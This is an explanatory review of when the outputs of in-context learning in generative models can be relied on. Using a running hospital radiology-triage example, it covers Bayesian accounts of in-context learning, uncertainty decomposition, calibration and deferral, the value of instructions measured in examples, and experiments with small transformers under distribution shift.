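# When the outputs of in-context learning can be relied on, and decision rules for deployment

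## What in-context learning is and what it means to rely on its outputs

In-context learning (ICL) means getting a generative model, a program trained to continue or complete data such as text, to do a new task by putting instructions or examples of that task in its input. Changing the input can change the task, while the model's weights, the numbers set by earlier training, stay the same. Large language models are the best-known models that work this way, but some models of images and numerical tables do too.

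Suppose a hospital wants to sort its radiology reports into urgent and not urgent. Someone pastes six old reports into a language model, writes the correct label under each, then adds a new report and leaves its label blank. The model fills in the blank. Each old report with its label is an *example* (research papers also say "demonstration" or "shot"), and the new report is the *query*. A request with an instruction but no examples is *zero-shot*. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so the label "urgent" comes with a probability, such as 83%.

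Getting an answer this way is easy, but acting on it is riskier. For example, if the model labels a brain haemorrhage "not urgent", the patient may wait while the bleeding continues.

Researchers have tried much the same thing with real systems. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a model that was given six sample reports in its prompt (the text given to the model) and had to find mistakes such as confusing left and right. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) had 23 language models sort twenty referral letters by urgency, a task very similar to the hospital's.

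### Where the method came from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large demonstration of in-context learning. At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The team, at OpenAI, built GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and did not change its weights for each task. Instead, they put as many examples into the input as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The team also trained smaller models and found that larger models often gained more from examples.

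A footnote in the paper leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises a task from its training. If the examples mostly help the model recognise a task, the hospital will gain little from carefully labelling examples of a kind of report that was absent from the model's training.

### How examples reach the model today

Context windows have grown a great deal. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, gives sizes from about 100,000 to one million tokens, and *AdapShot* (2026) describes a corresponding move from a few examples to hundreds. Developers usually put the examples in the system prompt, a standing message that goes to the model before each user's text. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that mirror the real use, vary enough to avoid unintended patterns, and carry tags that separate them from the instructions. Google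 Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* adds that clear instructions should always accompany them. OpenAI's guide also recommends fixing the exact version of the model and building tests, since two versions from the same family can give different results. An error rate that a hospital measures on one version may therefore not hold for another.

Software can also choose the examples separately for each query. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) converts each labelled clinical transcript in an archive into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each new transcript the same way, finds close matches in the archive and gives them to the model as examples. In the running case, the model would then receive the report on a child's skull fracture together with old reports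 on skull fractures, if the archive has any.

For tables of data, each example is a row. *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models* describes how TabPFN, a model built for tables, works. The user combines labeled and unlabeled rows, and the model produces probabilities for every missing label in a single pass. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives a limit of one million rows for the newest version.

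### A model, a set of examples and a task

*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) defines an in-context learning problem as a combination of a model, a dataset of examples and a prediction task, which determines how probable each valid answer is for a given query. A bad output can come from any of these three parts.

The model may be too weak for the task. Jesson and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, correctly labelled examples of two tasks. The model did far better than chance at sorting sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, but barely better than chance at judging whether two medical questions meant the same thing. For one pair of questions about dementia, the correct label was "similar", but half of the sampled answers were "different".

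A model can also make the wrong assumptions about what kinds of task are likely. In a demonstration with small models, one that had trained only on straight-line data gave ranges that were much too narrow when its examples followed a curve, so it was wrong with high confidence. A model that had trained on curves gave needlessly wide ranges for a straight line. Jesson and colleagues suggest by analogy that a very general language model may need more examples in a rare field, and that a highly specialised one may fail outside its own. (The analogy is plausible, but their demonstration does not test it on language models.)

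The examples can cause errors even when the model is capable. Somebody may have mislabelled two of the six reports, or six may be too few. Correct examples can also mislead. If every urgent report in the prompt happens to come from the emergency department, the letterhead predicts the label as well as the medical findings do, and the model may sort by letterhead.

The task may have no settled answer. In Roberts's study, the four rheumatologists independently sorted the twenty letters into five categories, from "within one day" to "within twelve months". All four chose the same category for only half of the letters. For eight letters, the agreed key accepted either of two neighbouring categories. A model's score of 100% against such a standard would not be meaningful.

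Four factors run through the research on how often these things go wrong:

- capacity, meaning what the model can represent and compute, which researchers usually approximate by the number of parameters
- the number of examples
- the quality of the examples
- specialisation, both of the model (did it train mainly on radiology?) and of the task (how far does radiology differ from ordinary text?)

These factors interact, so any single one is a poor guide. Roberts found that larger models did better with a short prompt that only named the urgency categories, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between size and accuracy. With a longer prompt that spelled out the local rules and listed typical conditions for most of the categories, the correlation vanished (−0.05), mainly because the weaker models had caught up. Roberts interprets this to mean that a large model can supply an unstated sorting policy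 itself, whereas a small one needs it written down. That may well be right, but the longer prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the change cannot be attributed to the examples alone. The test also used only twenty invented letters, so a different result on one letter changes a model's accuracy by five percentage points.

### Two reasons for a 50% answer

Suppose the six examples fit two sorting rules equally well, "urgent if there is new bleeding" and "urgent if the patient came through the emergency department". The query is a report on an emergency patient with no bleeding. The chance that the right label is "urgent" is 10% under the bleeding rule and 90% under the emergency rule, so a model that weighs the rules equally will output 50%. The model will also output 50% for a report written so vaguely that the chance is 50% under either rule.

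The hospital should respond differently to these two reports. One more correctly labeled example, of an emergency patient without bleeding, would largely resolve the uncertainty in the first report, but no number of examples will resolve it in the second. Uncertainty that more examples or a better model could reduce is called *epistemic*, and uncertainty from ambiguity or noise in the task itself is called *aleatoric*. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, between uncertainty from a lack of examples and uncertainty inherent in the prediction task.

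*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures total uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit when two labels are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. It divides this total into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if the model knew which rule applied, and the epistemic part is the rest. This division is based on the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a model weighs possible tasks against the examples. For the emergency patient, the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, while for the vague report the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric.

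Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is harder in a real model. Chung and colleagues built artificial two-label tasks in which they could raise one kind at a time. In the larger models, flipping more of the example labels raised aleatoric uncertainty and barely changed epistemic uncertainty, while moving the query further from familiar cases raised epistemic uncertainty and barely changed aleatoric. In the smaller models, both kinds moved together under either change, so a hospital with a small model could not use the separation to decide whether to collect more examples or call a radiologist.

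Researchers also disagree about which sources of uncertainty are aleatoric and which are epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) links aleatoric uncertainty to the examples and epistemic uncertainty to the model's parameters and settings. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects that a user can reduce the uncertainty from the choice of examples by choosing better ones, which makes it epistemic by definition. The objection seems right for anyone who controls the prompt. It even applies to the flipped labels of Chung and colleagues, because the hospital can correct them, although the noise is irreducible for a model that has only those examples.

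### Three questions about relying on an answer

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define reliability as a model's capacity to do its job accurately, consistently and robustly. That works as a general definition, but a hospital about to use a model has to answer three more specific questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another:

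1. Does this model, with these examples, suit the task of sorting reports?
2. Is its answer on this particular report right?
3. Should anyone act on the answer, given what a mistake would cost?

A model that suits the task can still get a particular report wrong, and a model that guesses will be right about some reports. An answer that is 95% likely to be right may be good enough for ordering a reading list but far from good enough for sending a patient home.

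Part of the confusion comes from the measures people quote. Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so when a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are right. Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group of cases. The groups might be wards or age bands, but here they are the urgent reports and the others.

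The table gives invented results for three systems on 1,000 reports, of which 130 are urgent. That share is realistic. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* describes one week of brain, head and neck scans across a health system, in which 155 of 1,155 patients had a critical finding. To keep the arithmetic simple, each system's confidence is the same for every answer.

| System | Urgent reports missed (of 130) | False alarms (of 870) | Average accuracy | Stated confidence | Worst-group error |
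|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 0 | 87% | 87% | 100% |
| B | 39 | 11 | 95% | 99% | 30% |
| C | 4 | 96 | 90% | 80% | 11% |

System A labels every report "not urgent", so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding urgent reports. System B has the best accuracy but misses three in ten urgent reports. System C is the worst calibrated, because its confidence is ten points too low, but it has by far the lowest worst-group error.

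Choosing between B and C requires judging how bad a missed urgent report is compared with a false alarm, and none of these measures includes that judgement. C makes 85 more false alarms than B but misses 35 fewer urgent reports, so C is better if one missed urgent report is worse than about 2.4 false alarms, as it surely is in a hospital.

The hospital also doesn't have to accept every answer. *Deferral* means passing a query to a person or another system instead of acting on the model's output. Staff often plan to defer cases where the model's confidence is below a threshold, which formal decision rules can set. This works only if confidence varies between reports and tends to be lower on wrong answers. A's confidence would not help staff choose which reports to check, even though it is perfectly calibrated, because it is 87% on every report.

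With system C, the staff could have a radiologist read only the reports marked urgent. That would be 222 reports instead of 1,000, and the 778 left unread would include four urgent ones. Roberts recommends something similar for referral letters, with a system that leans towards over-rating urgency and a mandatory clinician review of the most urgent categories. This review catches false alarms but misses the dangerous errors, which are urgent cases rated too low to be reviewed. Roberts found that some models, including otherwise strong ones, under-rated urgency even with the longer prompt, and therefore also asks for a continuous audit of those errors.

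These figures hold only for reports like those in the test. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it meets in use, can invalidate any of the measures above. If system A were moved to an emergency department where 40% of reports are urgent, its confidence would still be 87%, but it would be right only 60% of the time, even though the model had not changed.

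Prior Labs reports results for TabPFN-3.5 on a benchmark that includes shifts of this sort, such as predicting for a hospital not in the examples or for a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks still lead on new groups, later periods and very large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best of the older methods for new groups and later periods. These rankings only compare methods with one another, so a hospital cannot use them to work out how many more urgent reports it would miss in a new department. To find out, it has to label a sample of that department's reports and count the urgent ones the model misses.

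## What Bayesian theory predicts about examples, instructions and errors

A hospital can measure its error rate by counting mistakes on labelled reports, but the count doesn't show whether more examples, a clearer instruction or a better model would lower it. Bayesian theory makes predictions about all three. It describes the model as if it started with a probability for every possible task, called the *prior*, and updated those probabilities on reading the prompt. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by the probability of the examples under that task, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

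In the earlier example, the report on the emergency patient without bleeding had a 10% chance of being urgent under the bleeding rule and 90% under the emergency rule, and the two rules were equally likely. Suppose the prompt now includes one such report labelled "not urgent". That label had a probability of 90% under the bleeding rule and 10% under the emergency rule, so the probability of the bleeding rule rises to 90%. The chance that the next such report is urgent is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, down from 50%. A second example with the same label lowers it to 11%. Further ones cannot lower it below 10%, because one such report in ten is urgent even under the bleeding rule.

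### Examples as evidence about a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models pick up this behaviour from ordinary text. A document usually keeps to one pattern, and a model that predicts its next word well has to work out which. Short biographies, for instance, tend to run from name to nationality to occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that has recognised the pattern will continue with "Polish". The formula is

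$$p(y \mid S, x) = \int p(y \mid S, x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid S, x)\; d\theta$$

where *S* is the set of examples, *x* the query, *y* a possible answer and *θ* a possible task (Xie and colleagues write "concept"). The term p(*θ* | *S*, *x*) is the probability of the task given the prompt, and p(*y* | *S*, *x*, *θ*) is the probability of the answer if that is the task. The integral adds up the answers over all tasks, weighted by how probable each task is. The result on the left is the *posterior predictive distribution*. With only two sorting rules, the integral is the two-term sum that gave 18%.

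Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple text generators that step between unseen states), that the model has learned this mixture exactly, and that the task is in the mixture. Unlike training text, a prompt joins unrelated examples, such as one ending in "German" and the next starting with "Mahatma Gandhi", and each jump can distort the model's inference about the task. The proof therefore also requires each example to provide enough evidence for the right task over every other task to outweigh this distortion. It measures the evidence by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two tasks give to the same text. When this condition holds, each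 further example multiplies a wrong task's weight by roughly the same factor below one, so the weight shrinks exponentially. Longer examples help because the words in their inputs are also evidence.

The team tested this by training small models on an artificial language with five tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. In-context learning failed on five other tasks that were absent from training.

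Two other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. An ideal Bayesian predictor gives the same answer in any order if the examples are *exchangeable* (their joint probability does not depend on their order). In some settings, the models also did better with no examples than with a few, perhaps because the unnatural format made their predictions worse at first.

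Going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 81% to 85%, although both models predicted ordinary text equally well. Xie and colleagues suggest that size helps in-context learning in a way that is separate from better text prediction. The evidence is weak because the error margins overlap and the gain disappeared with the largest vocabulary.

### Recognising a task or learning one

A guarantee for infinitely many examples is little use to a hospital with six. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved one for finite numbers. Choose a tolerance *ε* and a failure probability *δ*. With enough training text and enough examples, the model's error rate will be within *ε* of the lowest that any method could reach on the task, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The numbers required grow only polynomially as *ε* and *δ* shrink. The assumptions are:

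- The task is one of those mixed together in the training text, and none of those is vanishingly rare.
- Training has brought the model's next-word probabilities close to the true ones.
- Within each task, the text before a line break is nearly independent of the text after it.
- Every token has at least some minimum probability in every context.
- The tasks differ from one another by a minimum KL divergence, and the best label is clearly more probable than the others.

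In this setting, the examples only shift probability towards a task that training already covered. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Their result holds even for prompts with randomly flipped labels, because the inputs are enough to identify the task.

This robustness to wrong labels comes with a limit on which tasks the theorem covers. Because every token has a minimum probability, a one-token label can supply only a limited amount of evidence, and the theorem requires tasks to differ by more than that amount. The inputs must supply the rest. Sorting film reviews and sorting radiology reports could meet this condition, but the hospital's two rules cannot, because they apply to the same reports and differ only in the labels. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a hospital with its own definition of "urgent",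 even if the definition was in the training text. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the training text as an open question. Models may still be able to do some of them, as *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that they can learn pairings of inputs and labels that were not available from training.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, ask where the remaining error comes from. They split the average squared error into two parts:

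error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the distance between the model's predictions and those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. More capacity and more training reduce it. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes because the examples do not fully determine the task. Only more examples reduce it. The error splits into these two parts for any model, so a hospital whose examples fit more than one rule cannot fix the problem by buying a larger model.

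Wakayama and Suzuki also show that uncertainty about which *kind* of task the prompt contains falls exponentially with the number of examples. In their test, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) had to tell linear from non-linear functions, and about three examples were often enough. Those two kinds of function are easy to tell apart. Distinguishing two triage policies that disagree on one report in fifty would take far more examples, because most samples of three would not contain a report on which they differ. Another theorem shows that when inputs differ from those in training but the tasks stay the same, only the Bayes gap worsens. Their bound on how training shrinks that gap covers only a simplified transformer that averages its examples.

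### What an instruction is worth in examples

Most prompts rely at least partly on instructions. The longer prompt in Roberts's referral study, for example, spelled out the local rules. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats an instruction as a change to the prior and works out how many examples would have the same effect.

In this analysis, an instruction has two properties. *Specificity* is how little the instruction leaves open, assuming it concerns the right task. A full list of urgent findings is much more specific than "mark serious findings as urgent". *Reliability* is the probability that the instruction concerns the right task. Even a detailed protocol may have low reliability if it could be out of date or someone could have pasted it from another department.

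To quantify these, Nguyen and colleagues use linear regression, which *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) used to study in-context learning. For example, a report's urgency score might be a weighted sum of five measurements. The five weights are the task, so its dimension *d* is 5. Each example consists of five random measurements and the resulting score, with noise of variance 1 added to the score. Before any instruction, each weight follows a bell curve around zero with variance 10.

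An instruction gives a value for every weight. With probability *p*, its reliability, the instruction concerns the right task, and the true weights lie around those values with standard deviation *τ*. Otherwise, the values are unrelated to the task. The instruction's specificity *c* is 1/*τ*², so an instruction accurate to about 0.1 has *c* = 100.

The instruction's *effective sample size* is the number of extra examples that would bring the error equally low without it. If ten examples plus the instruction do as well as thirty examples alone, the instruction is worth twenty. For a fully reliable instruction and no examples, the value follows in three steps:

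1. With the instruction alone, the best guess for each weight is the named value. Its average squared error is *τ*², or 1/*c*. The measurements have variance 1, so the squared error of the score is the sum over the weights, *d*/*c*. Here that is 5/100 = 0.05.
2. With *t* examples and no instruction, each example adds one unit of precision per weight on average. If the examples covered all combinations of weights evenly, the error would be *d*/*t*. Random examples cover some combinations poorly, and the gaps cost more than the overlaps save. The exact average is *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1), provided that *t* is above *d* + 1 and the prior says almost nothing.
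3. The two errors are equal when *t* − *d* − 1 = *c*, so the instruction is worth *c* + *d* + 1 examples.

With *c* = 100 and *d* = 5, the formula gives 106. It assumes an extremely vague prior, but the exact figure is still 105.9 with a prior variance of 10.

### When the instruction may be wrong

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the instruction concerns the wrong task. Without examples, nothing reveals whether it does, and the best prediction scales the named values down to 90%. Writing *τ*₀² for the prior variance of 10, the average squared error is

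*d* × [(1 − *p*²)*τ*₀² + *p*²*τ*²] = 5 × [0.19 × 10 + 0.81 × 0.01] ≈ 9.5

This error is about 190 times that of the reliable instruction. The error is about 0.55 when the instruction is right and about 90 when it is wrong, which is far worse than the 50 that results from having no information. Cases where the instruction is wrong account for about 95% of the average error.

A few examples are enough to match an error of 9.5. Each of the first examples roughly determines one combination of weights, and each undetermined combination adds about 10 to the error, so four examples reduce the error from 50 to somewhat above 10. By exact calculation, the instruction is worth about 4.7 examples. Making it perfectly precise would increase that by less than 0.01 examples.

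The fall from 106 to 4.7 depends on using average squared error, which weights rare large mistakes heavily. The instruction would look much better if judged by its typical error, because it is right nine times in ten. But a hospital has good reason to care about the tenth case, so average squared error seems a fair measure here.

Examples restore much of the instruction's value because the predictor can check the instruction against them. In this set-up, a correct instruction typically misses an example's score by about 1, and an irrelevant one by about 10. The ideal predictor uses these misses to update the probability that the instruction is relevant. But if the instruction is wrong, learning the right weights takes about as many examples as there are weights. The instruction's value therefore stays near 4.7 for the first few examples, then climbs to 6.7 after five, 18.5 after eight and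 83.5 after a hundred. By then, the error is small even when the instruction is wrong, so the instruction's precision in the other nine cases adds to its value again.

| Instruction about five weights | Worth with no examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and reliable | 106 | 103 |
| Precise, 10% chance of wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Vague (accurate to about 1.4) and reliable | 4.7 | 0.45 |
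| Precise and reliable, but covers only three weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

A vague instruction and a doubtful one can thus be equally useful at first but differ greatly in usefulness as examples are added. The instruction that covers three weights becomes more useful because the two missing weights cause most of the error until the examples determine them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend including examples with any instruction that may be wrong. The hospital should therefore combine a detailed protocol that may be out of date with recent labelled reports in the prompt.

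### How well trained models use instructions

These figures describe an ideal predictor. Real models may do worse, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context.

Nguyen and colleagues first trained small transformers on the regression task itself, with separate networks for different levels of specificity and reliability. The networks came close to the ideal predictor. The largest shortfall was for a reliable instruction with *c* = 10, which was worth 14.3 examples for the networks and 16.1 for the ideal predictor. The networks' squared error was about 0.7, compared with 0.49 for the ideal predictor and about 50 with no information.

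The networks did less well when the reliability of instructions differed between training and testing. Those trained with 10% irrelevant instructions gave an instruction a weight of about 0.88 even when every test instruction was correct, and got only 60% of its possible value. Networks trained only on correct instructions relied on them too much. When one test instruction in ten was irrelevant, adding the instruction increased their average error once the prompt held six or more examples. They kept following the instruction after the examples had contradicted it. Networks trained with just 1% irrelevant instructions avoided this increase in error.

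For language models, the team used a simpler task with a single unknown number. The prompt lists one, two or four draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 60 and asks for the next draw. An added sentence gives a value for the curve's mean and a standard deviation for that value. If the standard deviation given for the mean is 10, the sentence is as precise as 60²/10² = 36 examples. The extra *d* + 1 doesn't appear because it comes from random inputs, which this task lacks. With four examples, the ideal prediction puts 36/40, or 90%, of its weight on the stated value and 10% on the examples' average.

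The table gives the root-mean-square error against the true mean over 200 tasks. Averaging the examples alone would give errors of about 60, 42 and 30. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

| Predictor | Without reasoning (1, 2, 4 examples) | With reasoning (1, 2, 4 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 15.2, 16.3, 18.4 | 9.5, 9.4, 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6, 18.9, 18.1 | 9.5, 9.3, 9.3 |
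| Gemma 4 31B | 32.6, 39.1, 24.0 | 9.5, 9.3, 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 28.5, 33.6, 26.0 | 9.6, 9.3, 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 31.5, 30.5, 23.7 | 11.9, 32.2, 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 27.0, 9.3, 10.1 |
| Ideal predictor | 9.5, 9.3, 9.3 | 9.5, 9.3, 9.3 |

With reasoning, four of the six models were nearly ideal. Without it, every model did clearly worse. The instruction was then worth at most about 10 examples, compared with 34.6 for the ideal predictor by the same estimate. The models relied too much on the examples. In a larger run without reasoning, with four examples in the prompt, six open-weight models gave the stated value between 18% and 44% of the weight instead of 90%. This overreliance also explains why some errors grew as examples were added. For the three open-weight models in the table, the runs with and without reasoning also differed in software or settings, but Opus 4.6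 showed the same gap when only the reasoning setting changed.

The team then made one instruction in ten irrelevant. They disclosed this in the prompt and gave the range from which the mean would be drawn when the instruction was irrelevant. The instruction's ideal value fell from 34.6 to 5.0 examples. With reasoning, the value obtained was 5.0 examples for Opus 4.6, 4.8 for GPT-6 Sol and 3.2 for Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was about 1 for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

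The prompt's description of what holds if the instruction is wrong matters a great deal. In a version where the instruction was 50% reliable, the prompt first said only that the mean was otherwise "unknown". Only 10% of GPT-6 Sol's answers came within 2 of the ideal prediction, and most of the rest kept the instruction at half weight whatever the examples showed. When the prompt gave the range instead, 90% of answers came within 2. The comparison is slightly unfair because "unknown" does not determine a single ideal answer. Still, a prompt writer who doubts an instruction can apply this result by stating what holds if it is wrong.

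Another of the team's experiments is much closer to sorting reports. Each message has six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requests a payment, and a hidden rule about two of them decides its folder. There are 60 possible rules, and a specific note in the prompt narrows them to two. After two examples, the note was worth 9.9 examples for Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning, compared with an ideal of 11.4.

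GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had an even higher effective sample size, 13.5, but this is misleading. The measure compares a model with itself, and this model learned so slowly from examples that it needed many to do as well as it did with the note. Its squared error with the note was 0.130, against 0.027 for the ideal predictor. Anyone who measures an instruction this way should report the error as well.

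A model that does well on the number task can also do poorly when the instruction uses everyday wording. Nguyen and colleagues rephrased the instruction for Haiku 5.5 as "about" a value, "give or take" an amount. In one case, the stated value should have received 20% of the weight under the original wording, but the model gave it 72% with the new wording and 93% with a "±" sign. Neither phrasing defines an exact probability distribution, so weights other than 20% are defensible, but hospital protocols are rarely more exact.

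### What the linear setting leaves out

Nobody knows the dimension of a task like sorting radiology reports, so a hospital cannot calculate *c* + *d* + 1 for its own protocol. It can only estimate the protocol's worth by measuring errors with and without it, at several numbers of examples. The specificity and reliability of a real instruction are just as hard to determine from its text, and the probability that it is out of date is seldom known.

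In the model, each instruction also points to a single task and is either relevant or irrelevant as a whole. This excludes a protocol that is right about bleeding but wrong about misplaced tubes, or one that offers several possible policies. The model's examples are all random draws from the right task with modest noise, but a hospital may pick unrepresentative reports or mislabel some. Squared error treats a score that is too low the same as one that is equally too high, but for the hospital a missed haemorrhage is far worse than a false alarm.

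## Experiments with small models trained from scratch

Linear tasks are too simple to represent a radiology department's work well, but their simplicity makes them useful for experiments. Nobody knows the lowest error rate that any method could reach on the hospital's reports, or which similar tasks were in a commercial language model's training data. A researcher who invents the tasks and trains a small transformer only on them knows both, and so can measure exactly how far the model falls short of the best answer and change one thing at a time.

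### A transformer that fits linear functions

Most of these experiments copy the set-up of Garg, Tsipras and colleagues in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. As in the urgency-score example, each task is a set of weights and each answer is a weighted sum, in this case of 20 random numbers. The team trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million such tasks and no text, then tested it on new tasks.

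The answers contain no noise, so 20 examples are enough to determine the 20 weights. With 20 or more, least squares (the standard method for fitting a linear formula to data) makes no error. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Memory of the training tasks cannot explain this result. Even the best match among all 32 million training tasks would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task. Another model, trained on only 10,000 tasks, did almost as well as the first, although its best match would give an error of about 0.5. The models must therefore have computed something from the examples, but the method need not have been least squares.

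Garg and colleagues also changed the prompts at test time. Least squares would have an error of zero in every row of this table.

| Change from the training prompts | Transformer's error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of the 20 directions | 0.0006 |
| Query comes from a different region than the examples | 0.004 |
| Task weights three times as large | 0.028 |
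| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

When the query comes from a different region, the error is nearly seven times as high but still small, so the team is being generous in describing the model as unaffected. Tripling the inputs raises the error far more than tripling the task weights.

Networks with more parameters made smaller errors. The error often fell considerably on shifted prompts even where it fell only slightly on ordinary ones, so a test on ordinary prompts can understate the benefit of extra capacity.

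Training on one family of tasks can also improve accuracy on new tasks from that family. A transformer trained on random decision trees had an error of 0.12 on new trees after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used general method. Part of that gap arose because XGBoost lacked the information that only the sign of each input matters. Giving it the signs reduced its error to 0.31.

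### Inputs that training did not cover

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, moved the inputs further. Each input was ten numbers, which in training had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At test time they moved the mean to 2, which they call a mild shift, or to 4, which they call severe. Even the mild shift is large, since only about one training input in four million lies as far from 0 as a typical input under that shift.

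Shifting the inputs does not change the best way to predict, which is still least squares when the labels are noiseless and ridge regression, a version that shrinks the estimated weights towards zero, when they are noisy. A model that had learned either method for all inputs would not lose accuracy. Under the mild shift, the transformers lost accuracy gradually, while simpler networks that average over the examples became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither kind learned from its examples. The models' ranking on familiar inputs did not predict their ranking on shifted ones. If the same is true of language models, a hospital that chooses between two models by their accuracy on this year's reports may choose the one that is less accurate on next year's.

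*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves a similar result for a much simpler network, with a single linear layer of attention (the operation that lets a transformer combine different parts of its input). The network tolerates a change in the task or in the query alone, but not a change in the distribution of the inputs. Training it on prompts with many different input distributions doesn't fix this.

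Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a transformer on inputs that varied in only ten of 20 directions. Some of the test inputs varied only in the other ten. Least squares works equally well on either set, but the transformer did well on the directions it was trained on and failed on the others. The failure isn't very surprising, because training gave the network no information about how to treat those directions. Going from 20 directions in training to ten at test time, however, did no harm in the table above. These networks seem to cope when inputs vary in fewer directions than in training, but not when they vary in directions absent from training.

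Hill and colleagues also found that familiar prompts produced a characteristic pattern in the network's internal activity, and that errors tended to be lower on prompts that fitted the pattern. About 94% of familiar prompts fell within the expected range, compared with 19% of prompts from the unknown half. Checking for this pattern could flag unfamiliar prompts without correct labels, which would suit a hospital, but it requires access to the model's internals and would still miss about one in five.

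### How many tasks a model has to see

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how varied the training tasks must be. They trained transformers on between a handful and about a million linear tasks, with eight weights per task and some noise in the labels. They compared each model with two ideal predictors:

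- The recall predictor is the ideal Bayesian predictor for a prior that contains only the training tasks, so it can only average the answers that those tasks would give.
- The general predictor allows any set of weights, including new ones. In this setting it is ridge regression.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recall predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it moved towards the general predictor, and with about 33,000 it was as good as ridge regression on tasks it had never seen, though it had to give up some accuracy on its training tasks. This result shows that a transformer can do more than recognise tasks it has met. The theorem of Wies and colleagues does not cover this, because it applies only to tasks from the training mixture.

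The effect of extra training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, more prompts from the same tasks made the model better at new tasks, while below it they made the model worse because it drifted towards recall. Doubling the number of weights per task roughly doubled the threshold. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Greater capacity therefore lowers the error when training is varied, but up to a point it also raises the amount of variety that a model needs.

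The model trained on 10,000 tasks in the earlier experiment doesn't contradict this, although it was probably below its threshold. Below the threshold, models get better at new tasks before they get worse, so a model can still do well if its training ends early enough.

The lesson for narrow training is that a large dataset can still cover few tasks. A developer might train a model on a million radiology reports, all sorted under the policies of three hospitals. If each policy counts as one task, the dataset covers only three tasks, and adding another million such reports could make the model better at those policies and worse at a fourth. This is only an analogy, because the small transformers were trained from scratch, while a specialised language model usually starts from broad training on text.

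Training on many tasks may not be enough if the tasks are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each linear task as a direction, so that all the tasks form a sphere, and trains models only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen pole. The models handled tasks on the opposite side only once the training tasks extended to about 120 degrees from the pole (180 would cover the whole sphere). That angle was about the same regardless of the number of weights. Training on a thousand small variations of one sorting policy might therefore still count as narrow.

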